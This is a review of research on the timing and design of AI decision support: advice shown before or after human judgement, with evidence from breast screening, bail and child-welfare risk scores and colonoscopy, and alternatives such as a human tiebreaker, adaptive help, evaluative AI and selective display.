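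A technical fault caused the tool to show some workers wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could draw on what the caller had said and on the records, so a score that didn't fit the family may have looked odd.

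This shows that people can catch the AI's mistakes when they see its advice before deciding, at least if they have information of their own and have looked at it first. But every worker saw the score at the same stage, so they might have caught more mistakes if they had recorded a decision before seeing it.

Risk scores had little overall effect on judges' decisions in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*. In some cases, the court received scores for the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime, together with the other papers for the first hearing. In the rest, it received only the papers.

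The trial compared showing judges the AI scores before they decided with showing them no scores. Its random assignment makes it a fairer test than comparing courts before and after they adopt a tool. If scores shown first hardly change decisions, showing them later can't reduce their influence by much. This applies to this court and these scores, which use only a defendant's age and criminal record. Judges can read both in the file, so they may feel that the scores add little.

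### Breast screening

#### Older software

Mammography has the longest record of routine use. American clinics began adopting detection software in the late 1990s, and radiologists were meant to read each mammogram themselves before looking at the software's marks. The software predated today's deep learning and marked many harmless spots.

In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection software. At those seven, radiologists went from correctly clearing 90.2% of healthy women to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found did not clearly increase.

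In a later and larger study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman and colleagues (2015) also found no improvement with the software. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it. Those who worked both ways were worse at detecting cancer when they used it.

These studies recorded whether the software was in use, but not whether each radiologist finished her own reading before looking at the marks, so they don't show that second reading failed. A busy radiologist could have looked early, or searched less carefully because she knew the marks were coming.

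#### MASAI

The largest randomised trial of modern AI in breast screening is MASAI, which involved more than 100,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest risk and one radiologist read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists could see as they read.

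An analysis published in 2025 found that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, with 44% less reading work. The main result, which followed in January 2026, was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and may have been missed at the last one. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI support was not meaningfully worse, but the difference was too uncertain to show that it was better.

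These are good results for a system that gives its advice first, and they weaken any general claim that early advice harms experts. But the trial didn't isolate the effect of showing advice first, because it changed the number of readers, how images were allocated and the information on the screen all at once. A system that hid the marks until the radiologist had finished might have found more cancers or fewer, and would probably have saved less time.

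#### PRAIM

In PRAIM, a German study, radiologists could see some AI advice before they read a mammogram and some only afterward. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. The AI labelled images it considered clearly normal, and radiologists could see this label before reading them. For images it considered highly suspicious, it showed nothing during the reading. If the radiologist judged such an image unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert showed her the area in question and prompted her to reconsider.

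So when the AI labelled an image normal, the program showed that result before the reader decided, and when the AI had a warning, the program showed it afterwards. This makes sense if the aim is to save time on the many normal images without influencing where readers look on the dangerous ones. But if the AI labels an image containing a cancer as normal, the reader may look at it only briefly.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and they did not call back more women for further tests. The safety net went off for 3,959 of the 260,739 women in the AI group (1.5%). Radiologists then reconsidered, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in that group. German screening uses two readers, so the other reader might have caught some of these 204 cancers without the safety net.

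Radiologists accepted about a quarter of the alerts. Most of the rejections were probably correct, since roughly one alert in 20 led to a cancer diagnosis, but some may have reflected underreliance. People also resist advice more when it appears only after a disagreement than when it is shown with every case, as in the face-matching experiment.

Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the AI for each examination, so women were not assigned at random, and the researchers adjusted statistically for the resulting differences. The 204 cancers show that a warning after an unaided reading can correct serious mistakes. But no group received the warnings first, so the study could not test whether a later warning works better than a mark shown from the start.

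### Does unaided skill decline?

Early advice could also affect how well people later work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for finding polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The AI marks possible polyps on the live video, so the doctor sees its advice while searching. Afterwards, doctors at these centres used the AI for some colonoscopies but not others.

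In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of 795 patients examined without it. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, so a lack of basic training can't explain the drop.

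Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, and critics have offered other explanations. The centres performed many more colonoscopies after they introduced AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Patients were not randomly assigned to AI, and those examined without it may have been less likely to have adenomas. Doctors may also have searched less carefully because they had come to expect the AI's marks, a change of habit that is perhaps easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The result is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but weak evidence that AI caused a lasting loss of skill.

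It also can't show whether showing the AI's advice first was responsible, because no centre used the AI only after an unaided search. Doing so would be awkward during a live examination.

Experiments on learning test the effect of order more directly. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) had lay participants make choices about nutrition with help from a simulated AI, and tested whether they learned anything from it. In the first experiment, participants saw a recommendation and an explanation before they chose. They made better choices than people without help, but did not learn. In the second, participants chose first and then saw the same kind of help. Their choices improved again, but they still did not learn.

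Participants learned only in the third experiment, in which the AI gave an explanation but no recommendation, so they had to work out the answer themselves. Whether participants were given the answer seems to have affected their learning more than when they were given it. These were short online tasks in which participants picked up new facts, whereas the colonoscopists had an established skill to maintain. A doctor who must search the whole bowel before seeing the AI's marks keeps practising the search, even if she learns nothing from the marks.

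## Which other arrangements are more accurate, and at what cost?

When a user and the AI disagree, the user alone has to decide what to do, whether she saw the advice before or after giving her own answer, and people often decide badly. Some designs refer the disagreement to a second person. Others change what the user sees, or which cases she sees it on. Several have outperformed ordinary AI advice in tests, but the one with the most data needs extra staff, and one of the others was tested with information that a real tool wouldn't have.

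### A second person breaks the tie

Berger and colleagues compare ordinary AI advice with a design they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer and makes the final decision. At least one person has therefore approved every decision.

Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The final answer can be right in three ways:

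| First person | AI | Second person | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Not needed | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.560 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168 |

Overall accuracy is 0.826, which is higher than that of either the person or the AI alone. The design needs a second person in the 38% of cases where the first person and the AI disagree, for an average of 1.38 people per case.

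*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares the design with a majority vote of three people, in which the third votes only if the first two disagree. With the same numbers, the vote is right 78.4% of the time and takes an average of 2.42 people per case. Replacing one voter with the AI therefore raises accuracy and reduces labour by 43%.

The lead over the AI alone is easier to lose. If people are right 70% of the time, an AI that is right more than about 84.5% of the time does better without them. Correlated mistakes shrink the lead further. In six datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and re-arrest, the tiebreaker design beat the majority vote by 2 to 10 percentage points and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but the AI alone was more accurate in all six. An organisation would therefore choose the design to have a person approve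 each decision, probably with some loss of accuracy.

### Does the tiebreaker beat AI advice?

Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a design that uses a second person's answer whenever the first person disagrees with the AI. They reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks including diagnosing skin lesions, judging news headlines and predicting re-arrest. To simulate the design, they took answers that people had given without AI and paired them in every possible way.

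The tiebreaker design was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. (One passage in the paper gives the lower figure as 22%, but the table of results gives 20%.)

The two methods differed in how they settled disagreements between the first person and the AI:

| Situation | People who saw the advice | Tiebreakers |
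|---|---|---|
| AI right | 34% adopted its answer | 71% gave the same answer as the AI |
| AI wrong | 80% rejected its answer | 47% gave a different answer from the AI |

The tiebreakers were much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. Over all cases, the design was 10.4 points more accurate than AI advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. With these gaps, the two methods would be equally accurate if the AI were right about 53% of the time.

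The tiebreaker design doesn't protect against an inaccurate AI. When the AI was wrong, the design was 17 points less accurate than people working without AI. Cases that mislead the AI seem to mislead people too, so the second person often makes the same mistake. In the worked example, replacing the tiebreaker's 70% accuracy with the observed 71% and 47% lowers overall accuracy from 82.6% to 79.6%, slightly below the AI alone.

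#### Poor judgement of advice, or too little trust in it?

Berger and colleagues explain the result with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". Here, "yes" means accepting advice that contradicts one's own answer. The hit rate is the share of right advice that people accept, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then:

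discrimination d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

response bias c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means people accept right and wrong advice equally often, and a positive c means they tend to reject advice. On average, people accepted 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. They could barely tell right advice from wrong, and they rejected most of both. Berger and colleagues blame both weaknesses for the poor results of AI advice.

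The same formulas suggest that the second weakness matters more. Tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.48 and a c of about −0.31. They were hardly better than people who saw the advice at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they sided with the AI far more often. If people who saw the advice kept their d′ of 0.43 but had the tiebreakers' c, they would be right 79.3% of the time in the worked example, almost the same as with a tiebreaker. This calculation is only a rough guide because it uses averages over very different tasks.

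Showing the advice first tends to make people accept more of it, so the tiebreaker's lead over AI-before might be smaller than its lead over AI-after. The individual datasets show no clear pattern, though. In the three where people answered and then immediately saw the advice, the lead was 4.6, 4.7 and 5.8 points. Where the advice came with the case, it was 0.3 and 2.2 points for two sets of product reviews, 3.0 for news headlines, and 6.6 for spotting fake hotel reviews, the largest lead of all. The tasks also differ in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of when the advice was shown.

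The figures on disagreements apply better to AI-after than to AI-before. In six datasets, the researchers had the same person's unaided answer on the same case. In the other four, they had to estimate acceptance from a control group.

#### Weaknesses of the comparison

The study is a preprint, and its second answers came from people judging ordinary cases, not from people asked to break a tie. A real tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed, which might make her more careful or lead her to guess what the AI had said.

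The comparison is also between one person with advice and an average of 1.2 to 1.5 people, so some of the gain may come from the extra person. A fairer test would give the advised person a colleague's opinion on the same share of cases. Based on the paper's averages, an organisation that now has one person per case would pay for seven or eight extra judgements to get one more right decision. That expense could be worthwhile for suspected cancers but not for product reviews.

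The design's accuracy depends heavily on who breaks the ties. In the studies that allowed this analysis, the design was 6 to 17 points more accurate than AI advice when the tiebreaker was among the most accurate third of participants, depending on the first person's skill. It was 1 to 3 points less accurate than AI advice when the tiebreaker was among the least accurate third. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff only for the disputed cases, which would also limit the cost.

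They also compared the tiebreaker with AI advice that came with an explanation. The tiebreaker was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three losses were on the fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so a second person's judgment was little better than a guess. On this task, the tiebreaker had easily beaten the AI's answer shown on its own, partly because people followed that answer too little. But people who also saw how accurate the AI was did 6 points better than the tiebreaker.

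### Support that adapts to the person and the case

Another approach keeps one decision-maker but varies the help she gets. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues trained a program to choose among four options: no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation and explanation shown only on request.

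Lay participants chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person, such as an obese 31-year-old cook who wanted to become more flexible and lose weight. The researchers first gave 142 participants the four kinds of help at random. From these results, the program learned which kind worked best in each of 64 situations. Each situation was a combination of the type of question, what the participant seemed to know, how much they enjoyed mental effort, and whether the AI was right.

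The researchers then tested the program in experiments with 316 and 964 people. Whether or not they enjoyed mental effort, people who received help chosen for accuracy did better than those who always saw a recommendation and an explanation, which is a form of AI-before. Some also beat the AI. In the first experiment, those who enjoyed mental effort were right 75% of the time and the AI 71%. In the second, those who didn't were right 77% of the time and the AI 73%.

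These results probably overstate what a real tool could do, because the program had information on whether the AI's recommendation was right. It learned mostly to give help when the AI was right and to withhold it when the AI was wrong. A real tool with that information could correct its wrong recommendations, and Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic.

A journal version followed in 2026. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, says the system takes into account how confident the AI is. The school's description of the study gives the same task and numbers of participants as the preprint, so the article does not independently confirm the preprint's findings.

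For people who disliked mental effort, the program sometimes made wrong advice available on request instead of hiding it. This was safe because, in the earlier data, these people asked for the advice only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. A tool that waits for users to ask will therefore rarely help some of them, even when its advice is right.

Adapting the help didn't seem to annoy people. In the first experiment, each group trusted one of the adaptive versions more than constant recommendations, and in the second the researchers found no clear differences in trust or enjoyment. A version designed to help people learn beat the accuracy version on learning only in the first experiment, and only among people who disliked mental effort.

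Other researchers have tried adapting the AI's help to how much the user trusts or relies on it. Srinivasan (2025) proposes giving more reasons for the advice to users who trust the AI too little, and counter-arguments or a slower pace to those who trust it too much. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate*, adapt the help to how much each user overrelies on the AI. Their exploratory analysis suggests that the help people saw earlier affects how they learn to use the AI. If so, a program trained on people's first half-hour with a tool may suit them less well a month later.

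### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed a more radical change called "evaluative AI", in which the user picks a possible answer and the tool gives evidence for and against it. The tool may rule out unlikely answers or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual "recommend and defend" approach, which risks pushing users to accept the recommendation without question or reject it outright.

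*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool for images of skin lesions that lets a doctor look at the evidence for and against each of several diagnoses. The tool uses weight of evidence, which compares how likely a feature is if a diagnosis is true with how likely it is if the diagnosis is false. For example, if an irregular border appeared in 60% of melanomas and 15% of other lesions, seeing one would multiply the odds of melanoma by four. A feature found in 10% of melanomas and 40% of other lesions would cancel out that increase.

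*From Evidence to Decision* reports two experiments that compared evaluative AI with recommendations plus explanations. Evaluative AI led to more accurate decisions and less overreliance, with slightly more underreliance. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports that it didn't lengthen decision times. These results are promising, but they come from a single team, and a hospital would need much more evidence before replacing its recommendations with lists of evidence.

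The AI still influences the decision when the tool leaves out its recommendation. If a tool shows five strong points for melanoma and one weak point against it, the doctor can work out the recommendation, and she may find the evidence more persuasive than a bare label. In the second exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who disliked mental effort learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also overrelied on the AI more. The researchers suggest that some had thought about the misleading explanations and found them plausible. The explanations gave only one side, though, and evidence against the AI's answer might have helped.

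### Advice only where it is likely to help

A simpler option is to keep the ordinary recommendation but show it only for some cases. Noti and Chen built a system that gives advice only when it is likely to improve the decision, based on both the user and the case. In a large experiment, people made significantly better decisions with this system than with fixed advice. They also responded more positively to the advice they received.

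*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) adds the chance that the user will accept the advice. The user decides first, and the system either recommends an answer or stays silent. In a simplified version, the value of speaking up when the two disagree is:

chance she accepts × (chance the AI is right − chance she is right) − cost of considering the advice

Suppose the AI is right in 70% of such disagreements and the user in the other 30%. If she accepts the advice half the time, showing it raises her expected accuracy in these cases by 20 percentage points. If she accepts it only 5% of the time, the gain is 2 points, which may not justify interrupting her.

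The main difficulty is knowing which advice to hide. Suppose the AI is right in 75 of 100 cases. A user is right 60% of the time alone, 85% when she sees right advice and 35% when she sees wrong advice. The result depends on what the tool hides:

| What the tool hides | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.5 |
| All 25 wrong recommendations | 78.75 |
| 15 wrong and 15 right recommendations | 72.5 |

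In the last row, the tool hides most of its wrong recommendations and only a fifth of its right ones, but the benefit disappears. Right recommendations are much more common than wrong ones, so even a fairly accurate filter hides many right ones. The cases the AI gets wrong may also be harder than average for the user, which would make hiding its mistakes less useful.

People's beliefs about the filter also matter. In an experiment on personal finance, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants chose an answer and then saw either a recommendation or the words "No advice available". The instructions described any recommendation as "high-value input". People who believe this have good reason to follow any advice they see, so a wrong recommendation that gets through the filter could do more harm than one from a tool that always gives advice. As with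 drug alerts, they may also take silence as approval when it only means that the AI's confidence was low.

### When is AI-before still the sensible choice?

Studies have tested these designs against different kinds of advice and on different tasks, so their gains can't be ranked.

| Design | Accuracy | Time | People per case | Acceptance by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiebreaker | 4.45 points higher than AI advice, partly AI-after | Not measured | 1.2 to 1.5 | Not measured |
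| Adaptive support | Higher than AI-before, if the tool knows when the AI is wrong | No comparison reported | 1 | Trust as high or higher |
| Evaluative AI | Higher than recommendations with explanations | No increase found | 1 | Unclear |
| Selective display | Higher than fixed advice | Unclear | 1 | More positive response to the advice |

The tiebreaker suits organisations that already pay for two independent judgements, as many breast-screening programmes do. They can replace one reader with the AI and keep the other for every case, which should save labour. A clinic with one radiologist would have to find a second, and the first would search each scan without the AI's marks, which can save her time. For such a clinic, AI-before may be the only affordable way to use the AI, especially if patients are waiting.

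Showing the AI's advice first is also reasonable if the AI is clearly better than its users on the cases they see, and mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse. Spotting fake hotel reviews is an example, provided that users know how accurate the AI is. Asking users to answer first, or getting a second opinion from someone equally bad at the task, adds work for little benefit. The organisation still needs to check the AI's accuracy on its own cases.

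Adaptive and selective designs are worth considering once a tool can predict its own mistakes well. A developer can test this with little effort, before changing anything for users, by running the filter on past cases and counting the right and wrong recommendations it would have hidden. If the two counts are similar, as in the example above, showing all the advice from the start is simpler and probably no less accurate.
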